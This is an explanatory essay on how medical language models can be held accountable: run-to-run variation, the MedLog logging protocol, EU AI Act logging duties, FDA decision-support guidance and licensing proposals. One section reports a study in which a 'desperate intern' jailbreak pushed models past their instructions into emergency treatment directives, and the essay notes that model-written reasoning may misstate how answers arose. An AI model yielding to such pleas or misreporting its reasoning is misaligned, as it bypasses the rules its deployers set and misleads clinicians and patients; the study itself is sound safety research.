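### Doctors contradict themselves too

One objection to this view is that medicine has never held doctors to the same standard. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported that experienced radiologists contradict themselves 20% of the time when they judge the same chest X-ray on separate occasions. If patients can accept this inconsistency from a radiologist, it seems odd to reject a language model for it.

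Shyr and colleagues give the usual reply, that clinicians can explain the difference. A doctor who restarts apixaban after seven days for one patient and after four weeks for another might say that the second patient had fallen twice that month. A lawyer can check whether that is true, and a regulator can discipline the doctor if it isn't. A model can produce an equally fluent reason, but no one can discipline the model if that reason is false.

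This reply works only for differences that the doctor has noticed. A radiologist who calls the same image normal in March and abnormal in June probably doesn't know it, so can't explain the difference. The profession can still hold the radiologist to account for each reading by asking whether a competent colleague could have read the image that way. Accountability for human judgement therefore doesn't depend on repeatability.

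There is still a good reason to expect more of software. Nobody can show a doctor the same patient 100 times and erase the doctor's memory in between, so medicine has had to tolerate variation that it can rarely measure. A company can easily run this experiment on a language model, so it has little excuse for not knowing how often its tool changes its advice.

### A model can be consistently wrong

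A precision study wouldn't catch a tool that always told doctors to wait four weeks. The FDA points out that such a study doesn't measure the clinical reference standard, which is the best available way of establishing the right answer. Shyr and colleagues found little association between accuracy and consistency when they reran the same prompt, and no significant association when they reworded it. The smallest of their three models, Llama 3.2-1B, gave answers whose meaning varied least when the prompt changed. They suggest that this stability may reflect too little capacity to adapt to each prompt.

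People who want repeatable tools can accept all of this and still say that repeatability is necessary but not sufficient. Somebody can find, report and fix an error that recurs, and the fix then protects every later patient. Until then, the error affects every similar patient. A doctor who asks twice to be safe will get the same wrong answer and may take it as confirmation.

Rerunning is also more useful with a tool whose answers vary. If tool B has an 80% chance of being right on every case, and its runs are independent, taking the majority of five answers raises its accuracy to about 94%. Rerunning tool A leaves its accuracy at 80%, because it gives the same answer each time.

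Disagreement between runs can be useful. The junior doctor who asked five times about the woman with the ulcer got one stray answer of "four weeks", which was a reason to call a specialist. A tool set to give only its most likely answer would have answered "seven days" all five times, even if the odds had been 51 to 49.

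## The view that a full record matters more than a rerun

Some researchers think that in medicine, keeping a proper record of a model's answer matters more than whether the model would repeat it. The 2025 preprint *AI Cannot Be Reproduced* argues that identical reruns of a language model are "neither realistic nor especially useful". They are unrealistic because the model chooses words by chance and its output depends heavily on the computing environment. The claim that they aren't useful matters more, since engineers may yet make models repeatable. Even then, according to the preprint, anyone checking an answer would need to know which model and version produced it, with what inputs and settings, and under whose oversight.

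In the case of the woman with the bleeding ulcer, even a tool that always gave the same answer to the same input wouldn't help an investigator who didn't know what the junior doctor had typed. With a stored copy of the input, the investigator could check whether the chart summary mentioned the sealed ulcer.

The preprint calls this goal auditability. It recommends more detailed logs for riskier uses, and recommends that medical journals specify what authors must log, keep and share, rather than only asking whether they used AI. The preprint is mainly about AI-assisted writing and explanation. For clinical use, it draws on MedLog, a more detailed proposal.

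### The nine fields of a MedLog record

MedLog is a protocol, meaning a shared format and set of rules, for recording each use of a medical AI model. Noori, Boussina and colleagues proposed it in *A global log for medical AI* (October 2025) and later added results from four deployments. They modelled it on syslog, which computers have long used to report events such as errors to a central server. Hospitals already log who opens which patient's record, but those logs don't record what someone asked an AI model or what it answered.

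Each record has nine fields. The right-hand column below shows invented entries for the run in which the tool recommended four weeks.

| Field | What it holds | Entry for the woman with the ulcer |
|---|---|---|
| Header (or metadata) | Event number, time, server, MedLog version | Event 0417; day 2 after the bleed, 10:42:07; ward server 3; version 1.0 |
| Model | Model and version, with any databases it searched | Chart assistant 4.2, built on foundation model F, May release; guideline library of 1 June |
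| User | The software that called the model and, if possible, the person behind it | Chart assistant, for junior doctor no. 2281 |
| Target | The patient or other subject of the output | Patient no. 60935 |
| Inputs | Prompt, instructions and relevant settings | Standing instructions; chart summary, including "ulcer sealed"; "When should she restart apixaban?"; temperature 0.5 |
| Artifacts | Material produced along the way, such as retrieved text, reasoning and uncertainty estimates | Two guideline passages; the model's reasoning text |
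| Outputs | What the user saw | "Hold apixaban for four weeks because of poor kidney function." |
| Outcomes | What clinicians did and what happened to the patient | Doctor orders a four-week hold; stroke on day 19 |
| Feedback | Ratings or comments from users | Specialist, day 20: "Too long for a sealed ulcer." |

With this record, an investigator could rule out the missing-summary explanation in a minute. They could also see which guideline passages the tool had retrieved and check whether either supported a four-week wait.

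Some fields in the table are harder to fill in than they look. If a product calls whatever version of a foundation model is newest, its maker has to find out and record which version answered, not just the model's brand name. The user field must identify the software that made the call, but it has to identify the person behind the call only "when possible". Noori and colleagues note that naming one clinician is easier in an outpatient clinic than on a ward, where a team shares the work. If a record names only the chart assistant, it doesn't show who read the advice, and so who should explain the decision.

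### When the software creates a record

The software creates a record for every call to the model, whether it comes from a doctor, a scheduled overnight job or another AI system. It logs the first message, which contains the header, model, user, target and inputs, as the model starts work, so a record exists even if the model fails to answer. Later messages carry the same event number and add the output, the reasoning, the user's comments and, perhaps weeks later, the outcome. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification*, the technical description for programmers, makes each message write-once, so new information adds to the record instead of replacing it.

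Automatic logging also prevents a doctor from rerunning a question and keeping only the preferred answer. The junior doctor's five sessions would leave five records, four of them recommending seven days.

A clinical agent may call a model many times for one task, so MedLog uses two further numbers to link the calls. A run number stays the same throughout the task, and a parent number identifies the earlier event that each new event expands on. Suppose an agent hears a consultant say that the woman can restart her blood thinner next Tuesday. It calls the model to interpret the remark, search her chart for kidney function, and then draft the prescription. If the draft has the wrong date, an investigator can trace it back through the chart search to the remark and find where the mistake began.

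This is still mostly a design. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to define a single call when an agent splits up tasks, uses other software and updates its own memory. They list agent logging among the things future work should demonstrate.

### Storage, privacy and cost

Noori and colleagues estimate that MedLog would generate gigabytes to terabytes of data per hospital per day, compared with kilobytes to gigabytes for syslog. They give no total cost, but expect hospitals to need investments in storage and networks similar to those they made for electronic patient records. Agents would increase the cost, because one request can trigger many calls.

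They suggest several ways to save space. A record can hold a pointer to a scan instead of the scan itself. A hospital can keep full detail during a pilot and after a major model update, then switch to sampling or keep detailed records only for cases that look risky. Clinics with little equipment can start by recording only the header, model and outputs, and store records on a local device until they have an internet connection.

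But sampling makes the record weaker evidence. Low-risk interactions would be underrepresented, and Noori and colleagues warn that these interactions might reveal failures that develop slowly or clinicians' growing overreliance on the tool. A question about restarting a common drug could easily look routine, so the hospital might have kept only a brief entry for the woman with the ulcer.

The records also contain sensitive information about patients and staff. Noori and colleagues want hospitals to protect these records as they protect patient records, by limiting access by role, replacing names with codes and recording who reads them. They also suggest storing the AI's answers in the patient's chart and putting only pointers to them in MedLog, which would keep MedLog outside the legal medical record. A patient who asked for her medical records might then receive the answer but not the prompt,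 the settings or the model version. That fits badly with the hope in *AI Cannot Be Reproduced* that logs will make AI use "contestable rather than opaque". But Noori and colleagues also propose eventually letting patients download their AI records along with their other health data, which would largely solve the problem.

Vendors also have reason to hesitate, because a large collection of inputs and outputs could help a competitor imitate a model or reconstruct the instructions behind a product. Noori and colleagues suggest technical safeguards and intellectual property agreements to prevent this.

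### Who has tried it

Four hospitals or health systems have tried MedLog. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog* (2026), a notice from the Harvard group that helped create the protocol, describes the same four pilots. Examples beyond the research team's own pilots are hard to find. Employees of Epic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind helped write the paper, but this doesn't commit their companies to logging.

Perhaps the best evidence that logs can reveal hidden failures comes from the University Hospital of Bern, where the intensive care unit uses a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. Over 114 days, the hospital collected 223,840 records from 212 admissions. Staff had complained about alarms just after admission, and the log showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, so the hospital stopped sending doctors alarms from that hour.

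The log also revealed a problem that nobody at the bedside could see. Among patients whose circulation would fail within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when their last blood test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model was partly using a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried, so a low score could simply mean that nobody had tested the patient lately. Earlier testing had found only a minor effect, partly because it excluded time points with missing measurements.

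At Mount Sinai in New York, nearly three million records from an Epic model that predicts missed appointments showed that it underestimated no-shows in the evening. It predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss evening appointments, but 58.5% did. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of predictions, so an overall average would have hidden the error. In a pilot with 15 tetanus patients in Ho Chi Minh City, a model's alerts stayed frequent while patients were recovering.

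Only the San Diego pilot used a language model. At UC San Diego Health, the model read patients' notes and answered questions for a mandatory report on sepsis care. It answered each question seven times, and the system took the majority answer. Agreement is the share of the 21 possible pairs of answers that match, so one differing answer lowers it to 15 out of 21, or 71%. Average agreement was 95.4%, but it fell to 86.4% when the model had to identify an infection from free-text notes.

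None of the four pilots logged a language model advising a doctor on treatment. They provide good evidence that logs can help find patterns across many patients, but much less on whether a log can explain one piece of advice to one patient.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act makes logging a legal duty for some medical AI, though the duty doesn't apply yet. The Act's main requirements, including this one, cover "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Most software that companies sell to inform diagnosis or treatment is therefore covered, but the group generally excludes general-purpose chatbots that their makers don't offer for medical use.

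Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the product after sale and supervise its operation. Under Articles 19 and 26, the company that provides the system and the organization that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

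These duties require less than MedLog does. The Act sets minimum log contents for certain systems that identify people from their faces or bodies, but not for systems that give clinical advice. A company could arguably comply without storing the full text of every prompt and answer. Six months is also short for a medical dispute. If the woman's family first asked questions a year after her stroke, the hospital might already have lawfully deleted the log.

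The Act requires human oversight as well as logging. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. European law therefore treats records as support for supervision during care as well as investigation afterwards.

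The duties for medical devices were due to apply from August 2027. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026. CMS, another law firm, reports that it moved the date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the articles on logs and oversight.

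Even the 2028 date may not hold for medical software, because the EU is also revising its medical device law. In September, TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned that the revision could exempt medical devices from the AI Act's rules. TÜV-Verband represents German testing organizations, which earn money from assessing products, so it has an interest in keeping the requirements. The European Parliament's health committee has approved a text that largely keeps the Commission's original proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband criticized the committee's position too, again citing exemptions from the AI Act.

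### What a log leaves out

A log of one answer doesn't show whether the answer was typical. The entry "Hold apixaban for four weeks" would look the same whether the tool gave that advice one time in five or every time. If the answer was a rare accident, the hospital might prevent another one by using a lower temperature or a majority vote. If the tool always gives it, the hospital needs to warn every doctor who has asked about a similar patient.

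The log also doesn't show whether changing the input, such as deleting the old note about a fall, would have changed the answer. Storing the model's reasoning text doesn't solve this, because that text may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

Defenders of logging can reply that a good record lets an investigator test the model later. The investigator could load the stored input into the same model version at the same temperature and run it 200 times. If 40 answers were "four weeks", the true rate would probably be between about 15% and 26%. Further runs without the note about the fall would show whether it affected the answers. This is a strong reply, but defenders who make it concede part of the case for repeatable tools, because somebody must still be able to rerun the model, even if the answers needn't be identical.

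The ability to rerun the model may disappear. Writing about claims that AI can do original science, Mossel (2026) complains in *The Refutability Gap* that continuous model updates make results hard to reproduce. A hospital has the same problem if a company withdraws the version that advised the junior doctor. The log would still hold the version's name, but nobody at the hospital could run that version. A rerun can also use information that the model never saw, if the log holds only a pointer to the chart and someone later corrects the chart. The same can happen with a tool that searches live websites, unless the log keeps a copy of what the tool found.

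Hospitals can reduce this risk in advance. San Diego uses Llama 3.1, whose weights (the model's internal numbers) anyone can download, so it can keep a copy indefinitely. A hospital that relies on a company's private model could ask for a contract that includes access to old versions. It could also collect the evidence at the time of use by storing several answers to each question, as San Diego does, though seven answers take roughly seven times as much computing as one. MedLog's artifacts field can also hold uncertainty estimates, which might show that "four weeks" and "seven days" had been almost equally likely.

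Reruns can't show whether the doctor relied on the advice. In Bern, 74% of patients had a particular blood test within four hours after an alarm, compared with 60% at other times. The alarms may have prompted the tests, but doctors may also have noticed the same deterioration on their own. Similarly, the woman's record would show that the tool recommended a four-week hold and that the doctor then ordered one, but the doctor might have decided on four weeks before asking.

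People can also distort the record once it affects how others judge them. Noori and colleagues warn that a developer could report fewer adverse events by narrowing what it logs, without making the product safer.

The largest gap in the record may be the questions that clinicians ask consumer chatbots on their own devices, which MedLog can't capture. Most of the German trainees in general practice used AI this way.

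## The view that the clinician must be able to check the advice

Some people think the most important safeguard is that a clinician can check a tool's advice before acting on it. They accept that the tool's answers may vary, as long as a qualified person can review the basis of each recommendation and makes the decision. A junior doctor can do this check even after typing the question into a personal phone, where no hospital log will record it. If one run of the tool recommends holding apixaban for four weeks, the doctor compares the stated reasons with the chart and the guideline and rejects the advice, losing a few minutes but doing the patient no harm.

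The view also makes accountability simple to explain. A doctor who has checked the reasons for the advice can defend the decision as their own, much as they would after reading a textbook or taking a colleague's suggestion, so the model doesn't need to give the same advice if asked again.

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 wrote this view into American law for some software. As the bill headed to the Senate, Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software* quoted a supporter who called it common sense. He argued that if a physician "can double check the basis for any recommendation", the software is only supporting the physician, and the FDA shouldn't regulate it.

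### The four criteria

In American law, the category of medical devices can include software for diagnosing or treating disease. The Cures Act removed some decision support from the category. According to the statute's text on govinfo, the US government's online archive of laws, the exemption depends on what the software is for. The FDA divides the test into four criteria, and software has to meet all of them:

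1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
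4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't "rely primarily" on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

None of the four criteria for exemption requires the software to be accurate or to give the same answer twice. Congress left it to clinicians to catch bad advice, but the Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring exempt software back under the device rules after finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary must first publish the evidence and take public comments for at least 30 days, and must consider whether clinicians have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice.

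### What the FDA changed in January 2026

In nonbinding guidance, the FDA explains how it interprets the criteria. It published the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 6 January and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. This version replaced *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), which was stricter in several ways.

| Subject | September 2022 | January 2026 |
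|---|---|---|
| A single, specific recommendation | Fails the third criterion | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score | Fails the third criterion | The same leniency can apply, for example to future heart disease but not to a heart event in the next 24 hours |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail the third and fourth criteria | Fail the fourth criterion |
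| Causes of automation bias | A single output, or urgency | Urgency |
| Explaining the method | A summary of the "logic or methods" | A summary of the "general approach", in detail that suits the user |

The FDA's leniency towards single recommendations matters most for language models, which often answer a question with one plan. The FDA's examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms and earlier treatment, and software that offers a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Such software is still legally a device. The FDA has only said that it doesn't intend to act, and it could reverse that position.

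The 2022 version objected to single outputs because a clinician who sees one answer instead of a list is more likely to accept it without considering other information. The 2026 version drops that passage without giving a reason. The change is defensible, because adding bad alternatives to the only good option wouldn't help a clinician. But the maker judges whether only one option is appropriate, and the FDA doesn't review exempt products before sale.

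The revised guidance changes little for urgent decisions. The National Law Review noticed that the 6 January text had a leftover statement that time-critical software fails the third criterion. The FDA deleted that statement on 29 January. Such software still fails the fourth criterion, as it did in 2022, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The new leniency doesn't help, because it applies only to software that meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) also concludes that the overall approach to urgent decisions is the same, and notes that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical.

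Observers disagree about how much the guidance changed. In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the law firm Cooley calls the updates incremental. In *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) write that the FDA relaxed key device requirements, and they want research to keep pace with deployment. Their view of the change seems more accurate for a language model that recommends a single treatment.

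### What the software must disclose

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give clinicians four kinds of information:

- the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain it and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies
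- relevant facts about the individual patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the input

Two of the FDA's examples show that the last two items can determine whether a product counts as a device. One product ranks chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. It provides the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows the warnings on each drug's label, so it meets the fourth criterion. Another product ranks depression treatments in much the same way but doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest studies, so the FDA counts it as a device.

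The guidance also recommends that developers put the details that matter most for the decision first, to avoid information overload. This is good advice for a busy ward, but it lets the developer decide what the doctor sees first.

### The test applied to the woman with the ulcer

Suppose the tool that advised the junior doctor is sold as exempt decision support. The tool reads a written summary of the chart, including laboratory results and the specialist's report on the ulcer, so it probably meets the first two criteria. It would fail the first if it analyzed the camera images of the patient's stomach or the electrical tracing of her heart.

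The third criterion is harder to meet because this tool gives a single instruction. The FDA says a prioritized list of treatment options for atrial fibrillation would meet the criterion, and a tool that listed restarting after seven days, two weeks and four weeks, in order of preference, would be much like that example. With a single instruction, the company would have to rely on the FDA's leniency and argue that only one option is clinically appropriate.

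The variation between runs undermines that argument. At most one of "seven days" and "four weeks" can be the only appropriate option, so in at least some runs the tool presented a single answer when it shouldn't have. Meeting the criterion in this case depends on repeatability, but the guidance doesn't discuss reruns, and a company that tested each case once might never discover the problem.

The tool could meet the fourth criterion, since the doctor has several days to decide. It would need to name the guideline and its date, show how the woman's details match the guideline's conditions, and flag any missing information. If the summary had left out the sealed ulcer, a line such as "no record of treatment for the ulcer" would prompt the doctor to correct the summary.

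Suppose the doctor had asked for help two days earlier, when the woman arrived vomiting blood and her blood pressure was falling. The doctor would have had to decide whether to give a drug that reverses apixaban. The FDA lists very similar software among its examples of devices. It assesses the risk of poisoning by digoxin, a heart drug, and indicates an antidote for patients at high risk. A tool meant for the apixaban emergency would also be a device, even if it offered three options and cited a guideline for each.

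Many cases fall between these two. A surgeon might need advice about apixaban before an operation the next morning, and the guidance doesn't make clear whether that counts as time-critical.

### Whether instructions keep a model within the rules

Users can ask both questions in the same chat window, so a company that wants the exemption has to stop its model from giving directives in emergencies. The simplest method is to instruct it not to. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025, *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*) tested this method on 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3, which newer models have since replaced.

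The researchers told each model that it was a decision support tool without FDA authorization, and that it must support a professional's judgment without replacing or directing it. They then gave each model three requests in a row. The first asked about preventive care, and the second described an emergency: a cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose. The third was what they called the "desperate intern" jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model break its rules. The user claimed to be only an intern who didn't know what to do, and begged for help.

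The team ran each of the five scenarios five times per model because the answers vary, so each percentage below comes from 25 responses. They then repeated all the runs with a longer prompt containing 48 examples copied from the FDA's 2022 guidance. They counted a response as device-like if, for instance, it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment for an emergency.

| Request | GPT-4, device-like | Llama-3, device-like |
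|---|---|---|
| Preventive care, final answers | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency, with either prompt | 100% | 52% |
| Desperate intern, short prompt | 80% | 36% |
| Desperate intern, with 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

The instructions worked for routine questions but failed in emergencies, where the FDA most wants them to work. The examples didn't reliably help either. After the intern's plea, GPT-4 gave fewer device-like answers with the examples than without them, but Llama-3 gave many more. In a few preventive-care runs, Llama-3 began a device-like answer and then replaced it with an apology.

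Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That seems to conflict with their own table of examples, in which Llama-3's advice for the allergic reaction, the stroke and the overdose includes giving aspirin. Aspirin treats neither an allergic reaction nor an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

The researchers also acknowledge a legal limitation of the study. Whether a product is legally a device depends on its intended use, and most general models carry disclaimers that they are not for medical advice, so device-like answers don't automatically make a chatbot a device. A disclaimer is less convincing when a company markets a chatbot for health questions. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the intended use of ChatGPT Health includes diagnosis from symptoms, and that the FDA should intervene. The decision support exemption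 doesn't cover software that advises patients instead of professionals.

More recent evidence comes from *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), a November audit of the mental health treatments that models recommend to clinicians, caregivers and patients. When the request left the kind of treatment open, models suggested an average of 11.8 interventions per response. These responses are closer to the lists of options that the FDA exempts, though a dozen options are a lot to check. The audit didn't repeat Weissman and colleagues' test, so it doesn't show whether current models follow instructions better in emergencies.

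Another approach is to restrict the sources a model uses and seek approval for it as a medical device. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports that Prof. Valmed, which searches a curated database of guidelines and published literature, became the first language model to be approved as a medical device, in Europe in 2025. In the United States, an FDA discussion paper from August 2026 would grade the risk of generative devices partly by how independently they act, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

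### What "the basis" can mean for a language model

The basis of an old-fashioned alert is the rule that triggers it. For a language model, "basis" could mean the sources it cites, the patient facts it used, a description of how its developers trained and tested it, or the reasoning it writes out.

Cited sources are the easiest to check. *Rethinking Guideline Delivery in Nephrology* argues that giving a model a guideline's text makes its answers more transparent and verifiable, and reduces invented claims. However, Xu (2026), in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, warns that a citation may be fabricated, or may be real but not support the claim. The second problem is harder to spot. For example, a doctor would have to open the guideline to notice that a four-week recommendation cited a genuine passage about ulcers that nobody had managed to seal.

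A genuine source can still give a doctor little reason to follow the advice. In *Curbside Chatbots*, models cited the FDA in 19.9% of responses, and the next word was nearly always "approved" or "cleared". They rarely mentioned the bodies that write treatment guidelines. A drug's approval doesn't explain why it would suit a particular patient better than another approved drug.

A list of every patient fact the model read doesn't show which facts affected its advice. The FDA criticizes a hypothetical mammography product because clinicians couldn't learn the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". The apixaban tool might have the same problem. Its explanation attributed the four-week wait to poor kidney function, but changing the chart suggested that the old note about a fall had made the difference.

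A description of training and testing helps the doctor judge how far to trust the tool in general. It doesn't help the doctor judge a particular answer, because the description is the same whether the tool advises "seven days" or "four weeks". Developers could also report how often the advice changed between runs, which would be useful but isn't specifically requested in the FDA's list.

The remaining thing a clinician could check is the model's stated reasoning. Xu argues that the real basis of an answer is the series of word probabilities inside the model, which no clinician can inspect, and that an explanation written afterwards is just more output. If the law meant this by "basis", no language model could qualify. But the FDA accepts a summary of "AI/ML techniques" as part of the explanation, so it doesn't seem to expect clinicians to follow every calculation.

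Defenders of clinician review can better reply that a doctor can judge an argument without knowing what caused someone to make it. If the guideline supports seven days for a patient with a sealed ulcer and a high risk of stroke, that choice is justified whatever happened inside the model. This reply works when the reasons given are complete enough to settle the question, but less well when the model leaves out the fact that drove its answer, because the doctor then can't object to that fact.

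How easily a clinician can check a model's advice depends on the question. In Xu's own example, an invented 82-year-old weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level, a measure of kidney function, of 1.7 mg/dL. The model's answer is the full dose of apixaban, 5 mg twice a day, with a false statement that the patient doesn't meet the criteria for a lower one. The drug's label calls for half that dose when a patient meets two of three conditions: age 80 or over, weight of 60 kg or less, and creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient meets all three. Xu's hurried physician approves the full dose anyway, but anyone who opened the label could find the mistake in a minute. Deciding when to restart apixaban after a bleed means weighing the risk of a clot against the risk of another bleed, and a plausible argument for the wrong date is much harder to dismiss.

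Even a careful clinician can check only the answer they are shown. Two doctors with the same question might be told "seven days" and "four weeks", each with a real citation and a sensible explanation, and neither would know about the other answer. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) assumes that a clinician will review the advice and decide, but still recommends testing whether answers stay stable when the question is reworded and whether the reasons support the recommendation.

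How much variation is tolerable depends on how many bad answers clinicians catch. If the tool is wrong 20% of the time and doctors catch three quarters of its errors without rejecting any good advice, 5% of patients still get the wrong plan. If doctors catch only a quarter of the errors, 15% of patients get the wrong plan. The FDA's examples assume a user with enough time and training to assess the evidence, but in some specialties most of the questions clinicians ask OpenEvidence are outside their own field.

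## The view that the system should be examined like a clinician

Clinicians may be too busy to check everything a language model tells them, even in their own specialty. *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) quotes Chevon Rariy, a doctor on the FDA's digital health advisory committee, who calls clinicians "already burnt-out and stretched thin" and says that asking them to audit every output isn't realistic. Hospitals trust doctors without checking their every decision because the doctors have passed exams, trained under supervision and kept up their certification. Some researchers want language models to earn trust in the same way.

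### Proposals to license AI

Bakul Patel, who works on digital health regulation at Google, and David Blumenthal, of Harvard's school of public health, made this argument in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026. According to Craven, they think the rules for medical devices are a poor fit for generative AI, because no company could test every possible conversation before selling a tool. They would treat the technology "as a novel form of intelligence, not a traditional medical device". A tool would sit the same certification exams as doctors, work under expert clinicians as a junior doctor does, and later be retrained and recertified. They leave open whether the FDA or a new national board would run the scheme. Patel's employer, Google, makes language models and so has an interest in whether device rules apply to them.

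Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more detailed plan in *JAMA* in April 2026. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* is about agents that decide on care without a clinician reviewing each case. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman described how the plan would work in a rural clinic that had lost its doctors:

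1. The AI takes all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, plus any relevant specialty exams, and has to score at or above the median of recent human candidates.
2. It sees a set number of patients at the clinic while human clinicians review its cases.
3. It receives a licence for a defined set of tasks in that setting. For example, it might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician.
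4. It renews the licence every year or two, with monitoring in between.

Most current products would probably pass the exam. An early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score in 2023 (Digital Health Insights, *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026), and models have improved greatly since then. The supervised period would therefore have to do most of the screening.

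Eric Bressman and colleagues had proposed licensing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025, and their proposal went further into what would happen after a tool was licensed. According to Penn LDI's summary, updated tests for each skill would be rerun every year. Each hospital would also decide which of the licensed tasks to allow, so it could let a tool summarize charts but not advise on blood thinners. A board would hear complaints and could put a tool on probation, demand changes or revoke its licence. It would also keep a public list of the models it had disciplined.

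Examining the system like a clinician offers a way to hold someone accountable for advice that nobody can reproduce. A medical board can discipline a doctor over a pattern of bad decisions without asking the doctor to repeat one, and an AI board could do the same for a model with a pattern of bad answers. If the model lost its licence, the consequences would fall on the company, which would lose sales. This would meet Bovens's condition that an actor may face consequences.

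The comparison with doctors also appeals to people who want AI in clinics sooner. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, has three classes of licence and four levels of autonomy. It would guarantee companies a decision within 90 days of a complete application. It would also require two-thirds of the licensing board to approve any rule that restricts an AI's tasks or limits market entry, so a bare majority couldn't pass such a rule over safety concerns. Bergman wants Congress to set a single federal competence standard that binds the states, which would leave much less room for bills like this.

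The American Medical Association rejects the idea of AI practising alone. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). But in August 2026, Emanuel and others wrote in *JAMA* that superior autonomous AI would probably be ready for some medical tasks by 2030, and that keeping humans involved might make outcomes worse. Licensing doesn't require taking a side in this dispute, because a board could license a tool only for supervised use.

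### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA states that the paper proposes no change in policy and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal authority to do what it describes. Formal guidance may be years away. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and took several years to follow it with the main guidance.

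The FDA describes its approach as "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices through FDA review, reports that the agency cites Patel and Blumenthal, the *JAMA* licensing plan, and a 2025 article by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. The agency adopts their comparison with clinicians but not their remedy, so generative AI tools that count as devices would still be regulated as devices and would not be licensed.

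The FDA would test the finished product, set up as the company means to sell it. A foundation model's exam results would count for little on their own, because a product's instructions, document search and user interface can all change how it performs, as the law firm WSGR explains. Testing the finished product seems right, and it avoids a weakness Bergman sees in the federal government's voluntary checks on powerful models, which examine the model even though the clinical risk depends on how someone deploys it.

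### Two axes of risk

The amount of testing would depend on a product's position on a grid. One axis is how independently the software acts, with four levels:

- It gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for heart disease risk.
- It directs an action, such as urging someone to seek emergency care.
- It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts entirely on its own.

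The other axis is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Among the FDA's examples, as Innolitics relates them, advice to use hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash is low risk, while advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency department visit is high risk, though both are only information. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks lower on this axis than ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

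The tool that told the junior doctor to hold apixaban for four weeks was directing an action, and the potential harm was a stroke or a fatal bleed. An agent that drafted the prescription for a doctor to approve would move one level along the first axis. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't move a product back, because the FDA would judge how directive the advice is in practice. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* advises companies to check whether their product's advice is directive, even if they market it as purely informational.

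Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether risks are greater when the user is a patient, who may be less able to judge an answer, and is asking about tools for generalists. The FDA is also concerned about chatbots that become more directive as a conversation goes on. For example, a doctor might start by asking for the evidence on restarting blood thinners and, ten messages later, be given a date for a particular patient to restart them.

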